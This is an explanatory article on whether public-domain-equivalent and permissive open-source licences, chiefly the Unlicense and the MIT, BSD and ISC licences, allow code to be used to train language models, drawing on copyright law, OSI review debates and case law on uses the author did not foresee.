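# Whether the Unlicense and other permissive licences allow open-source code to be used to train language models

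## How copyright licences apply to code used in training

Open-source software is published with its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Companies and researchers train large language models on very large amounts of this code, much of it copied from public hosting sites such as GitHub. Many authors chose a permissive licence, which allows nearly any use and does not require derived works to carry the same licence. Some chose a public-domain-equivalent text such as the Unlicense, in which the author gives up copyright or grants every right without conditions. Most of these texts were written before generative models and do not mention training. Whether they allow it depends partly on their wording and partly on copyright law, which determines when anyone needs a licence.

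### What copyright protects in a program

Copyright in a program arises when someone writes it, without registration or a notice. In the United States, the owner then has the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a modified program or a translation into another programming language. The exclusive rights differ somewhat in other countries, but nearly all countries reserve copying, adapting and distributing to the owner.

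Copyright protects expression, which for a program means the text the programmer wrote. It does not cover the idea behind the program, the method it uses or what it does when it runs. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation, and the EU directive on computer programs excludes the ideas and principles that underlie a program. A programmer who reads someone else's sorting routine, understands it and writes a new one does not infringe copyright. Courts also give little or no protection to a short piece of code that can practically be written in only one way. A model that has learned how people usually open a file in Python therefore holds no protected expression from that code, but one that can reproduce four hundred lines of a particular parser, including the comments, may do so.

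According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, an author who publishes code without a licence keeps all rights to it, and nobody else may reproduce, distribute or adapt it. Anyone who posts code publicly on GitHub does accept terms of service that let other users view the repository and fork it (make their own copy on the site). But *No License*, a page on the licence-choosing website that GitHub created, warns users not to treat this as permission to use, modify or share the code for any purpose. Model developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cautions that the phrase may mean only "available on the internet".

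### Permission and legal exceptions

A licence is permission from the owner to do something that copyright reserves. The grant, which sets out what the recipient may do, therefore tends to resemble a list of exclusive rights. Google's *What is a License?* compares three grants, none of which lists training. The MIT licence covers the rights to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense"; the Apache License permits reproduction, derivative works, public display and performance, sublicensing and distribution; and version 3 of the GPL permits copying, distribution and modification.

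Whether a licence permits a use of code matters only if that use needs the copyright owner's permission. Some uses do not, because they take nothing that copyright protects or because an exception covers them, such as fair use in the United States or the EU rule on text and data mining. The U.S. Copyright Office also distinguishes licences from other defences when it writes that the steps in building a generative model may infringe "absent a license or other defense".

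Most open-source licences permit copying on conditions, for instance that copies keep the author's copyright notice. Someone who needs that permission and ignores the conditions infringes copyright. If the law already allows the copying, breaking the conditions does not turn it into infringement, and the owner's remaining option is a contract claim. A contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Cloning a repository from a public page is fairly weak evidence of agreement, while clicking "accept" before downloading a data set is much better evidence. Even then, the owner has a claim only against the party who agreed, not against everyone who later receives the code.

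If a court treats training as fair use, a developer may train on code largely regardless of whether it has an MIT licence, a GPL licence or no licence. If the court rejects that defence, whether the developer may train on the code depends on the wording of its licence.

### Five acts between repository and output

"Training" loosely refers to a series of separate acts that involve different rights. The Copyright Office's report is the fullest official account of these acts, but its authority is limited. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) pointed out that the Office had issued only a pre-publication version and that even a final version would not bind the courts.

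A developer first collects code by cloning repositories or downloading an existing archive, then moves the files between storage systems, converts their format and selects subsets. These steps make copies, and most commenters on the U.S. Copyright Office's study accepted or did not dispute that this involves the reproduction right. Deleting the files after training does not undo the copying.

Developers then clean the raw files by removing duplicates and low-quality files and cutting passages with little training value, such as navigation buttons and "like" counters on web pages. In source code, an obvious candidate for removal is the header, the comment block at the top of a file that often names the author and the licence and recurs almost unchanged throughout a project. The Office's examples come from ordinary text, but they also show developers removing copyright information. The makers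 of the Pile, a large collection of training text, removed it from biomedical abstracts, and Meta told a California court that it had stripped it along with other repetitive text, as part of standard industry procedure. Saving the cleaned file makes another copy and, if the edits are substantial enough, perhaps a derivative work. In the United States, removing a header may also violate section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects copyright management information, including author names, copyright notices and licence terms conveyed with a work. A section 1202 claim is separate from a claim for infringement of the exclusive rights, and it requires proof about what the remover knew or intended.

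The next step is training. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software splits the training text into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket, and at each position the model calculates how probable every possible next token is. If a Python file contains "for i in range" and the model gave "range" a low probability after "for i in", the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this for each token in an enormous number of files, until the model predicts well even on code that was not in the training data.

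According to the Office, training can involve the reproduction right in several ways. Developers copy the data set onto fast storage, the hardware holds batches of text in memory while the model processes them, and the finished weights may contain copies. The short-lived copies in memory may not count, because US law requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". In *MAI v. Peak*, an appeals court held that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors met that test. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC*, another held that a buffer that kept pieces of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds did not. The question probably matters little here, since the developer has already made many durable copies.

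The EU definition leaves less room for argument, because it covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that training a language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction. His opinion does not bind the Court. The case concerns a chatbot's use of news articles, and he considered the questions about training hypothetical.

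### Memorisation and the release of a model

Whether the weights contain copies depends on memorisation, which means the storing of training text in the weights such that the model can reproduce it. Researchers call the recovery of that text "extraction". *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that "memorisation" is a technical term and doesn't imply human-like memory.

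AI companies told the Copyright Office that a model holds no copy of its training data, only statistical relationships. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, reply that learned patterns can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between", and that a specific enough pattern is the training text itself. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. If the model picks each word at random according to these probabilities, it will complete the sentence at least 14% of the time when the user supplies only the first word, and at least 72% of the time when the user supplies the first two. Whether a model "contains" a text is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much of the text the user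 supplies.

OpenAI called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study that put the rate for one model at about 1%, but the training set held more than 200 million documents, so even that rate could mean a great deal of text. Models memorise more when they are larger and when the same passage appears many times in their training data. Repetition seems particularly relevant to code, because projects copy whole files and libraries from one another.

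The legal analysis is simpler for releasing a data set than for releasing model weights, because a data set contains the files in full. Publishing it involves the rights of reproduction and distribution and, in the EU, the right of making works available to the public. Whether releasing weights involves these rights depends on what the model has memorised. The U.S. Copyright Office sees a "strong argument" that copying weights reproduces any works the model has memorised, and on that view a person who merely downloads the model could also infringe. The Office does not accept that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training set; the model must be substantially similar to the particular work. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers does not distribute them, but it still copies them between machines.

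Courts have split on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data, though none of the disputes described here was about software. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court found the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that a later Munich judgment against the music generator Suno found four distinct infringements: copying for training, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. US courts have rejected the theory that a model is automatically a derivative work of its training data, but according to Lemley and Cooper they have yet to decide whether weights can be a copy. They expect a functional test under which a model contains a work only if extracting it is straightforward.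 Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, but the test they predict would still leave developers liable for the works that are easiest to extract.

The last act to consider is generating code. Output that closely matches a protected program reproduces it, and output that adapts one may be a derivative work. A programmer who ships the result in a product also distributes it. Code that performs the same function but is written differently does none of these things. The Copyright Office postponed the question of how to divide liability between the provider and the user. Many coding assistants also search the web or open other repositories while they work, so copied text may come from a file the system has just retrieved. That is a separate act of copying, and it would occur even if the model had never trained on the file.

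### The families of licences

Public-domain-equivalent licences (the Unlicense, CC0 and 0BSD) impose the fewest conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache mainly require that copies of the code keep the copyright notice and licence text, which is known as a notice condition. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a derived work to license it on the same terms. If code has no licence, all rights are reserved. All three kinds of licence broadly allow copying and modification, so they differ much less on private copying than on what someone must do when distributing the code or something derived from it.

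Good figures for how common each licence is are surprisingly old. The breakdown by GitHub (2015) covered only projects that had a licence:

| Licence | Family | Share of licensed projects, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Permissive | 44.69% |
| GPL version 2 | Copyleft | 12.96% |
| Apache | Permissive | 11.19% |
| GPL version 3 | Copyleft | 8.88% |
| BSD 3-clause | Permissive | 4.53% |
| Unlicense | Public-domain-equivalent | 1.87% |
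| BSD 2-clause | Permissive | 1.70% |

A further 15.68% fell under "other". The published shares, including those of two smaller copyleft licences, add up to nearly 104%, so they are best read as approximate.

More recent data cover families of licences but don't give a reliable breakdown by individual licence. In *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk put permissive licences at 73% of licensed projects in 2025, down from 82% in 2022. It warned that the fall may come from small samples, and data on published software packages show no similar shift. The MIT licence is probably still the most used. The Open Source Initiative's *Top Open Source licenses in 2025* counted 1.53 million views of its MIT page and 344,000 of its Apache 2.0 page, though page views measure curiosity more than use.

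RedMonk estimates that 80% or more of the projects in its largest source have no licence. Some of these may have licences that were missed, since GitHub's detection tool compares a repository's licence file with a short list of known texts, and some programmers state their terms only in the README. Even so, a model developer who relies on licences has to leave out most public projects, while one who copies everything depends on a legal exception for most of them. The mix of licences also depends on where the code comes from. Version 2 of the GPL is 34 times more common on GitHub than in the package registries that programmers install software from, so a training set built from registries will contain far less copyleft code than one cloned from GitHub.

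## The Unlicense

The Unlicense is a short text that programmers copy into a project to give the code away without conditions. The software developer Arto Bendiken released it in January 2010. On 1 January, he announced in *Set Your Code Free* (Bendiken, 2010) that he was moving all his open-source software into the public domain, where no copyright applies.

He complained that programmers spend hours checking whether open-source licences are compatible, and pass over good libraries when they aren't. He also objected on moral grounds, because he saw a licence statement as a threat to use the force of the state against users who disobey it. Until then he had used the MIT licence, which he thought very close to the public domain except that it requires attribution. He regarded it as a compliment when companies put his code into closed products.

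Programmers could already dedicate code to the public domain, but they had no standard wording for doing so. In *The Unlicense* (2011), a review of the text's first year, Bendiken wrote that the "perceived legal morass" would have pushed people towards a very permissive licence instead. He therefore combined the public-domain dedication from SQLite, a widely used database engine, with the warranty disclaimer from the MIT licence. A GitHub search in March 2020 found 133,188 repositories under the Unlicense. The project's website, *Unlicense Yourself*, reported more than 358,000 in November 2024, and its list of users includes the video downloader youtube-dl and the search tool ripgrep.

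### The text, clause by clause

The first paragraph of the Unlicense declares the program "free and unencumbered software released into the public domain". The second allows anyone to "copy, modify, publish, use, compile, sell, or distribute" the software, as source code or binaries, "for any purpose", commercial or non-commercial, and "by any means".

The third paragraph of the Unlicense dedicates "any and all copyright interest" to the public domain, for the benefit of the public and to the detriment of the copyright holders' heirs. It describes this as "an overt act of relinquishment in perpetuity" of present and future rights. The phrase fits US case law such as *Hampton v. Paramount Pictures* (1960), in which a federal appeals court held that owners can abandon a copyright only by an overt act that shows they intend to.

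The fourth paragraph provides the software "as is" and excludes all warranties and liability. The exclusion covers the warranty of noninfringement, so the publisher does not promise that the code is free of other people's rights. An optional last line links to the project's website.

In *Dissecting the Unlicense*, posted later in January 2010, Bendiken called the list of permitted acts "merely illustrative" and wrote that people may do anything they want with the software. They may put it into proprietary products, relicense it, and omit the Unlicense and the authors' names, although he considered credit a courtesy. He added that authors who adopt the text promise not to enforce copyright, even against uses they dislike.

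Neither Bendiken nor the Unlicense project appears to have taken a public position on model training, although he is now chief technology officer of an AI company, Haltia.AI. His 2010 posts leave little doubt that the text he drafted would allow training. But each programmer who adopts the Unlicense makes a separate declaration, and many have probably never read those posts, so a court would presumably give more weight to the Unlicense's wording than to the posts.

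### How the grant applies to training

Collecting code is the step in training that the Unlicense most clearly covers. Its permission to "copy" includes cloning a repository, and "by any means" includes automated crawlers as well as people. However, the author cannot release anyone from the terms of the website that hosts the code, because the host sets those terms.

Cleaning the files and training on them involve more copying, some modification and, in ordinary language, a use of the software. The words "for any purpose" contain no exception for purposes that came later, even if few programmers in 2010 had large language models in mind, and the dedication extends to future rights. The developer may also remove headers, since the Unlicense does not require anyone to keep them. A claim under section 1202 for removing copyright management information would also be difficult. The statute requires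 that the remover lacked the owner's authority and knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would assist or conceal an infringement, and copying does not infringe if the author has allowed all copying.

The Unlicense expressly allows anyone to publish and distribute the source code, so a developer may release a data set that contains it. The developer may also charge for the data set and need not include the licence file or a list of authors.

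The argument that the Unlicense doesn't cover distributing code memorised in a model's weights seems weak. It relies on the second paragraph, which allows distribution "either in source code form or as a compiled binary". A file of weights is neither, so an author could read the permission narrowly, as covering only those two forms. But the phrase more naturally means that binaries are included as well as source, and the same sentence permits modification and distribution "by any means". Where the dedication in the third paragraph is valid, the question doesn't arise, because no copyright remains.

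Generated code that reproduces or adapts an Unlicense program falls under the same permissions, so whoever receives it may sell it or relicense it without naming the original author. If the grant is valid, a developer or user can carry out all five acts without meeting any condition. Few licences go this far, and some programmers would like model developers to prefer those that do. *Concerns about AI code in the kernel* (Ellie, 2026), part of a discussion on the Linux kernel's mailing list, suggests that training data should carry licences that require no attribution and allow relicensing under the kernel's GPL. The Unlicense meets both requirements. Ellie, who is not a lawyer, thought that most public projects on GitHub lack such a licence.

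### Countries where authors cannot give up copyright

Reference works differ on what kind of document the Unlicense is. SPDX's *The Unlicense*, an entry in a standard list of licence names, labels it a public domain dedication. *The Unlicense*, the entry on GitHub's licence-choosing website, calls it a "license with no conditions whatsoever" that also dedicates works to the public domain. The distinction matters in countries whose law does not let authors dedicate their works to the public domain.

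German law is the standard example, and Kreutzer, in *Validity of the Creative Commons Zero 1.0 Universal Public Domain Dedication*, calls it one of the strictest systems in the world on this point. An author's right in Germany combines moral rights, such as recognition as the author, with exploitation rights, such as copying and distribution. Moral rights belong to the creator personally and pass only to heirs. Because German law treats the two kinds of rights as inseparable, an author cannot transfer or waive the exploitation rights as a whole either. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965) does let a joint author waive a share of the exploitation rights, but that share goes to the other joint authors, not to the public.

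German authors can still license their work, and Kreutzer notes that a broad enough licence has nearly the same practical effect as a waiver. The Unlicense therefore allows training in Germany only if its second paragraph works as a licence even when the public-domain dedication around it fails.

*Worldwide Public Domain Dedication (WPDD)* (2022) points out that an author receives separate copyrights from many countries, and that giving up one leaves the others in place. Courts usually apply the copyright law of the country where the copying happens. Even a program by an American author could therefore be free of copyright in a data centre in Virginia but still protected by copyright in one in Frankfurt.

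### The Open Source Initiative's review

In January 2012 a member of the licence-review mailing list of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, suggested considering the Unlicense. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, replied by pointing to an earlier discussion of "crayon" licences, his name for licences that programmers write without legal expertise. Lawrence Rosen (2012), a licensing lawyer, agreed with him in a one-line message.

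Moen (2012) gave the fullest criticism in *OSI, legal conditions outside the "four corners" of the license*, going through the text paragraph by paragraph. He wrote that the second paragraph grants rights that the first has just destroyed, which is pointless but harmless. He considered the warranty disclaimer "tragically broken" because authors who have given up ownership can no longer require anyone to accept the code without a warranty. If Moen is right, the authors might face warranty claims, but developers who train on the code lose no permission.

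Moen also argued that the MIT licence would give Bendiken everything he wanted except the ideological point of leaving the "copyright game". But Moen overlooked the licence's notice condition, and Bendiken wanted to stop demanding attribution. That condition matters to anyone who publishes a data set of other people's files.

Rosen softened his position within months. In 2004 he had argued that nobody could truly put software into the public domain. In March 2012, during a debate about another public-domain dedication, he accepted, based on *Hampton*, that owners can abandon copyright, and he judged the risk to users minimal.

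In March 2020, Steffen Jaeckel brought the Unlicense back to the OSI and requested "legacy approval", a route for licences already in wide use. One member of the list immediately objected that the public-domain dedication fails in countries such as Germany and that the text has no fallback licence. In *Request for legacy approval*, Fontana (2020), a specialist lawyer from Red Hat, supported approval because so many projects used the text and its terms met the OSI's definition of open source. He said he would not necessarily support it under the stricter process for new licences. Chestek (2020), a lawyer who chaired the OSI's licence review committee, wrote in *Request for legacy approval* that the words "public domain" were naive and probably incorrect even in the United States. But she read the second paragraph as an expansive licence grant that covers all situations.

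Thorsten Glaser, a software developer, disagreed and began a thread titled *veto against Unlicence*. Glaser (2020) argued that the second paragraph only explains the first. In his view, a licence depends on copyright, there is none according to the text, and the third paragraph contains no fallback. Berkus (2020) replied that no lawyer had objected so far and asked him to find one outside the United States who shared his view.

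Šuklje (2020), a lawyer from Slovenia, replied with the opposite view. He wrote that Slovenian copyright law is similar to Germany's and does not allow a dedication to the public domain. He argued that the Unlicense meets the law's requirement that a licence be in writing, and that its second paragraph names enough rights for people to use, study, share and improve the program. He expected a court to conclude that a lay author wanted to release the code into the public domain and, where that was impossible, to give everyone the rights in the second paragraph. He still would not recommend the Unlicense, because he thought CC0, a public domain dedication from Creative Commons, did the same job much better.

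Langley (2020), a lawyer, was less confident. He explained that under German law an author cannot validly transfer copyright to the public, however clearly they state that wish, so without a licence the author's heirs might sue. He later called the chance of a court treating the Unlicense as a failed transfer "non-remote", and said he did not advise clients to distribute software under it. Chestek (2020) replied in *veto against Unlicense* that other open-source licences carry similar risks, and that such a clear statement of the author's wishes would be hard for heirs to overcome.

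The OSI's board approved the Unlicense on 12 June 2020. The committee's recommendation, which Chestek (2020) posted to the list, reported "general agreement that the document is poorly drafted", but also that the lawyers who had commented, from the US and elsewhere, agreed that courts would most likely interpret it as a licence. Langley too thought a court more likely to follow the author's intention, but the recommendation omits his warning about the remaining risk. The committee put the text in its "Special Purpose" category instead of the category for popular licences that Jaeckel had requested. Approval means only that the terms meet the OSI's definition, and the committee did not consider model training.

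The argument for reading the second paragraph as a licence is stronger. On Glaser's reading, an author who tried to give up every right would keep them all, and Kreutzer notes in his analysis of CC0 that the declarer's intention is highly relevant to interpretation. Bendiken himself wrote in 2010 that people in countries hostile to public-domain dedications should treat the text as an extremely permissive licence. But no court appears to have decided the point, and some careful users won't rely on the licence reading. Atkinson (2020), in *Request for legacy approval*, said that he had to treat Unlicense code from German authors as proprietary until there was good case law.

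Even if the Unlicense could not be read as a licence, an author who sued would still have difficulty enforcing the copyright. Kreutzer observes that legal systems usually prevent owners from enforcing rights after declaring that anyone may use the work freely. Common-law courts do this through estoppel, and German courts through the duty of good faith in section 242 of the Civil Code. This would give a model developer a defence, though a defence is less secure than permission. The developer could also rely on any copyright exceptions that apply to code without a licence.

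### Moral rights, patents and withdrawal

Even a valid licence leaves moral rights in place where authors cannot waive them. The German act gives authors the right to recognition of their authorship and the right to prohibit distortions that could harm their legitimate intellectual or personal interests. Šuklje lists similar rights for programs in Slovenia. An author could in theory invoke the right to recognition against a data set that leaves out names, or against generated code that reproduces a program without credit. But the German act also lets the author decide whether a work carries a name, and someone who places code under the Unlicense has arguably decided that others may omit it. The right against distortion seems unlikely to matter much for ordinary source code.

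The Unlicense does not mention patents. A patent protects what a program does, such as a compression method, and the owner can enforce it even against someone who wrote the code independently. Smith (2020), in *Request for legacy approval*, suggested that the verbs "use" and "sell", which also appear in patent grants, might grant an express or implied patent licence. Atkinson, posting later in the same thread, doubted this because the Unlicense's third paragraph gives up only rights under copyright. The uncertainty probably matters little for collecting files or training on them, because copying a description of a method does not normally carry out the method. It matters more to a company that runs generated code.

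Chestek recalled that some licensors tried to withdraw their permission when the Linux project adopted a code of conduct. If a US court treats the Unlicense as abandonment, the author has no copyright left and cannot withdraw permission. If the court treats it as a licence, section 203 of the Copyright Act lets the author or the author's heirs end the grant during a five-year period that generally begins 35 years after it was made, and no contract can remove this right. For the earliest Unlicense projects, that period would begin around 2045. The right does not apply to works made for hire, which include most code that employees write for their employers.

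Termination would affect the five acts differently. The statute lets people continue to use a derivative work prepared under the grant before it ended. This could cover a model that counted as a derivative work of the program, but probably not a data set of unaltered files. Nobody could make new copies under the terminated grant.

Section 31a of the German copyright act normally requires a written contract to grant rights for types of use that are still unknown, but not when the author grants everyone a simple right of use free of charge. It also lets authors revoke a grant for such a use until three months after the user has sent them notice of it. It is unclear whether training a language model counts as a separate type of use, or whether an author could revoke a public licence in this way.

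### CC0, 0BSD and MIT-0

Later critics of the Unlicense usually recommend another text with the same aim. In *Don't use the Unlicense*, Morgan prefers CC0 or 0BSD, partly because "unlicensed" normally describes code that nobody has permission to use.

CC0 explicitly addresses the risk that a dedication may fail. The author first waives all copyright and related rights, including moral rights, as far as the law allows. If any part of the waiver is invalid, the author instead grants everyone an unconditional, irrevocable and free licence for any purpose. As a last resort, the author promises not to take action against people who use the work as intended. Kreutzer concludes that the waiver is invalid in Germany, evidently the situation the fallback licence was written for.

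CC0 expressly reserves patent rights, which is a weakness in a software licence. Creative Commons withdrew it from the OSI's approval process in 2012 after members objected to that clause. The Fedora Project, which produces a version of Linux, had recommended CC0 over the Unlicense, but in July 2022 it stopped accepting CC0 for code for the same reason. It still allows CC0 for other content.

0BSD and MIT-0 avoid the question of dedication because the author keeps the copyright and grants a broad licence, which German law permits. Rob Landley first used 0BSD for Toybox, a set of command-line tools. 0BSD is the short, permissive ISC licence without the half-sentence that requires people to keep the notice. MIT-0 removes the same requirement from the MIT licence.

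| Text | Year | Legal form | Patents | OSI approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicense | 2010 | Dedication, with a permission that probably works as a licence | Not mentioned | Yes |
| CC0 | 2009 | Waiver, with an explicit fallback licence and a promise not to sue | Expressly reserved | No |
| 0BSD | 2013 | Licence without conditions | Not mentioned | Yes |
| MIT-0 | 2018 | Licence without conditions | Not mentioned | Yes |

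The four texts have nearly the same effect for model developers. None requires a notice in a data set, a model or its output. They differ mainly in how certain the permission is outside the United States and in how they treat patents. An express patent grant, such as the one in the Apache License 2.0, offers more protection than any of them.

### Publishers who do not own the code

Under all four texts, a publisher can give away only what they own. A programmer might put an UNLICENSE file in a repository that contains a library copied from a GPL project, code written for an employer, or patches from contributors who never agreed to the dedication. The file has no effect on those parts, and a developer who copies them for training has no licence from their owners. In the United States, good faith is not a defence to infringement, although it can reduce the damages.

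Mixed ownership is common enough that the Unlicense project gives instructions for avoiding it. On its website, the project advises maintainers to ask major contributors for an explicit dedication of their work, preferably in a digitally signed waiver, and to keep a record of the signatures. If someone makes significant changes as an employee, the project may also need a disclaimer signed by a company officer. Kreutzer describes a similar rule for CC0, under which anyone other than the author needs the author's authority, usually through a written contract, to make a valid waiver. Many small repositories probably have no such records, and a model developer outside the project sees only the licence file.

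Sometimes a project's licensing statements contradict each other even when the publisher owns all the code. In *Licensed, License-Free, and Unlicensed Code* (2010), Bendiken complained of projects whose README had a copyright notice with "All rights reserved", followed on the next line by the Unlicense. He thought these authors only wanted to say who had written the code. A court might well agree, but software that sorts repositories by licence has to choose between the two statements without an explanation from the author.

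The Unlicense gives a developer no claim against the publisher if the licence label turns out to be wrong, because its disclaimer excludes any warranty of noninfringement. Someone who adds one library to a product can look through the library's history and write to its maintainer, but that is impractical for a training set drawn from millions of repositories.

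## The MIT, BSD and ISC licences

The MIT, BSD and ISC licences are named after the institutions that first used them: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California at Berkeley (the B in BSD) and the Internet Systems Consortium. Authors who use these licences keep their copyright, which the Unlicense gives up, and let anyone use the code as long as copies carry a notice. The standard texts are in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* and *The 2-Clause BSD License*, and in SPDX's *ISC License*.

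| Licence | What it permits | What must carry the notice |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | To "deal in the Software without restriction", with a list of eight examples from "use" to "sell copies" | "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" |
| BSD 2-clause | "Redistribution and use in source and binary forms, with or without modification" | Redistributions of source code and of binaries |
| ISC | To "use, copy, modify, and/or distribute this software for any purpose" | "all copies" |

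A common variant of the BSD licence has a third clause, which forbids users of the code from using the authors' names to promote their own products. This clause has little bearing on training.

### What the grants permit

MIT has the broadest grant. In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Mitchell (2016) considers "to deal in the Software without restriction" the licence's most important words for users. "Deal in" has no fixed meaning in copyright or patent law, so a court would ask what the parties understood by it and would find the wording deliberately open-ended. He thinks this gives users a strong argument even for a use that neither party had thought of. He wrote this years before GitHub released its coding assistant, Copilot, so he was not taking a side in the dispute about AI.

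He doubts, however, that the words "including without limitation" before the list of examples work reliably, because a judge who has read the examples may assume that "dealing in" software means something similar. His doubt matters little for training, since "copy" and "modify" are both on the list.

The BSD grant does not contain the word "copy". It permits redistribution and use, and using a program is not one of copyright's exclusive rights. But permission to use source code would mean very little without permission to make the copies that use involves, so a court would almost certainly read the grant as covering a cloned repository. The phrase "in source and binary forms" also helps a model developer, who works with the source. However, BSD has no equivalent of MIT's "without restriction" or ISC's "for any purpose", so the developer has less wording to rely on.

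The ISC licence expressly permits copying for any purpose. Its history shows how narrowly an owner can read a list of permitted acts. Until July 2007 the licence gave permission to "use, copy, modify, and distribute" the software, and FOSSA's *Open Source Software Licenses 101* recounts that the word "and" caused trouble. The University of Washington had used similar wording for its email program Pine, and later claimed that people could modify or distribute the program but could not distribute modified versions. The Internet Systems Consortium changed "and" to "and/or" in the ISC licence.

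Several lawyers have since applied grants like these to training. Meeker (2025), in *Heather Meeker on AI Coding Assistants and OSS License Compliance*, argues that open-source licences let people do anything with the code, on conditions that mostly apply when they distribute it. She writes that training is "literally, permitted by the license". In Terms.law's *Training on open source code* (2025), the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov likewise describes internal training on MIT and BSD code as "squarely inside those grants".

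Emanuilov and Margoni, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, give the fullest reasoning in *Forget Me Not*. They argue that training consists mainly of copying, sometimes with adaptation or communication to the public, and that most open-source licences permit those acts, subject to their conditions. Their argument does not require a licence to use the word "training", because copyright law has no separate exclusive right to train. They acknowledge that no court has settled the point, and they do not go through the licences one by one.

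### Uses the author did not foresee

A programmer who released a library under the MIT licence in 2008 probably expected other programmers to build it into their products. Few would have imagined a company copying it to train a commercial model that writes code, perhaps in competition with the author. American courts have been deciding similar disputes, which they call "new-use" cases, for about a century. Most have been about films.

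One of the best-known cases concerns Disney's *Fantasia*. In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney, for $6,000, to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for use in one motion picture. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and took in more than $360 million. Boosey & Hawkes, the publisher that then owned the copyright, argued that a licence from 1939 could not extend to home video. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. Walt Disney Company* (1998).

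The court held that judges should decide such cases on the licence's wording. If the words more reasonably include the new use than exclude it, an owner who wants to keep the rights to that use has to write an exception. The judges saw little point in asking what Stravinsky had intended, because people have no intentions about something they are not thinking about. They also refused to favour either authors or companies. On this approach an MIT author would probably lose, since "without restriction" is at least as broad as "in any manner, medium or form".

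The Second Circuit did not decide whether the new use must have been foreseeable when the parties signed, because Disney had shown that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939. An author who published code in the 1990s could still argue that the licence does not cover training, because nobody then foresaw a market for training data.

Other courts have read licences more narrowly. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a licence to use music in a television production did not cover videocassettes. It reasoned that copyright exists for the benefit of authors. In *Rey v. Lafferty* (1993), the First Circuit reached a similar result for Curious George cartoons licensed for "television viewing". Many of the largest model developers are based in California, so an author who sued there could cite *Cohen*,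 the more favourable precedent.

*Cohen* and *Rey* might not help a copyright owner much against the MIT or ISC licence. The licences in those cases covered one medium, television, and the owners objected to use in another. The MIT and ISC licences instead list permitted acts, including copying, and moving a source file to a training server is copying in the ordinary sense. The BSD licence is more exposed to this argument, because a court could read "use" of a program to mean only running it or building on it.

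In *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, Rothchild and Rothchild, a law professor and a machine-learning researcher, apply the same cases to GitHub's terms of service. The terms let GitHub "parse" and "analyze" users' uploaded code, but Rothchild and Rothchild think some courts might limit those words to functions users knew about before Copilot, such as search. This doubt carries less weight for the MIT licence because its grant is far wider.

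The argument about foresight also weakens as authors release new code. GitHub announced Copilot in 2021, and an author who has chosen the MIT licence since then can hardly claim that training was unforeseeable.

The best-known legal opponents of Copilot have mostly relied on attribution instead. The Saveri Law Firm, which represents programmers suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that Microsoft may not treat open-source code "as if it were in the public domain". Its co-counsel Matthew Butterick had already described Copilot as "primarily an engine for violating open-source licenses" (Butterick, in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*). On the website GitHub Copilot Litigation, the lawyers contend that the training itself violated authors' rights under 11 licences that require attribution, including MIT. This argument holds only if the duty to include a notice already applies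 during training.

### When a notice is due

The two notice conditions in the BSD licence begin "Redistributions of source code must retain" and "Redistributions in binary form must reproduce", so a company that keeps its training copies to itself does not have to include the licence notice. The notice conditions in the MIT and ISC licences refer to "all copies" and do not mention distribution. Read literally, they also cover a copy that never leaves the company's servers.

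Mitchell nevertheless reads the MIT condition as applying when "you give someone a copy". He points to the notice's purposes, which are to let recipients know that they have permission and who wrote the code, and to keep the warranty disclaimer with the software. A private copy has no recipient, so a notice on it would serve none of these purposes.

Everyday programming supports the view that the MIT licence's notice condition does not cover private copies. A compiler discards comments, including any copyright header. If the condition covered private copies, a programmer who compiled an MIT-licensed tool and moved it to her own laptop without the licence file would infringe copyright. Developers who choose the MIT licence are unlikely to want that.

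The literal reading has some support, though. The BSD licence limits its notice condition to redistribution, and the MIT licence could easily have done the same but does not. Emanuilov and Margoni write that most licences' conditions apply only on distribution, but their detailed example is version 3 of the GPL, which expressly frees private copies from conditions, and the MIT licence has no such sentence. Meeker and Terms.law also link the conditions to distribution, but they do not discuss the words "all copies".

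Mitchell's reading seems much more likely to prevail, but a cautious developer does not have to rely on it. The MIT licence does not specify where the notice must appear, so the developer could save each project's copyright line and licence text in a file alongside the training data. This would cost almost nothing compared with training a model.

Of the three licences, only MIT uses the phrase "substantial portions". It does not define the phrase, and "the Software" seems to mean the whole project to which the licence is attached. Someone who copies one helper function from a library of 40,000 lines could therefore argue that the function is too small a part to need a notice, but that the licence still permits the copying. The author could reply that any excerpt large enough to need permission under copyright law is substantial. No court appears to have settled the question.

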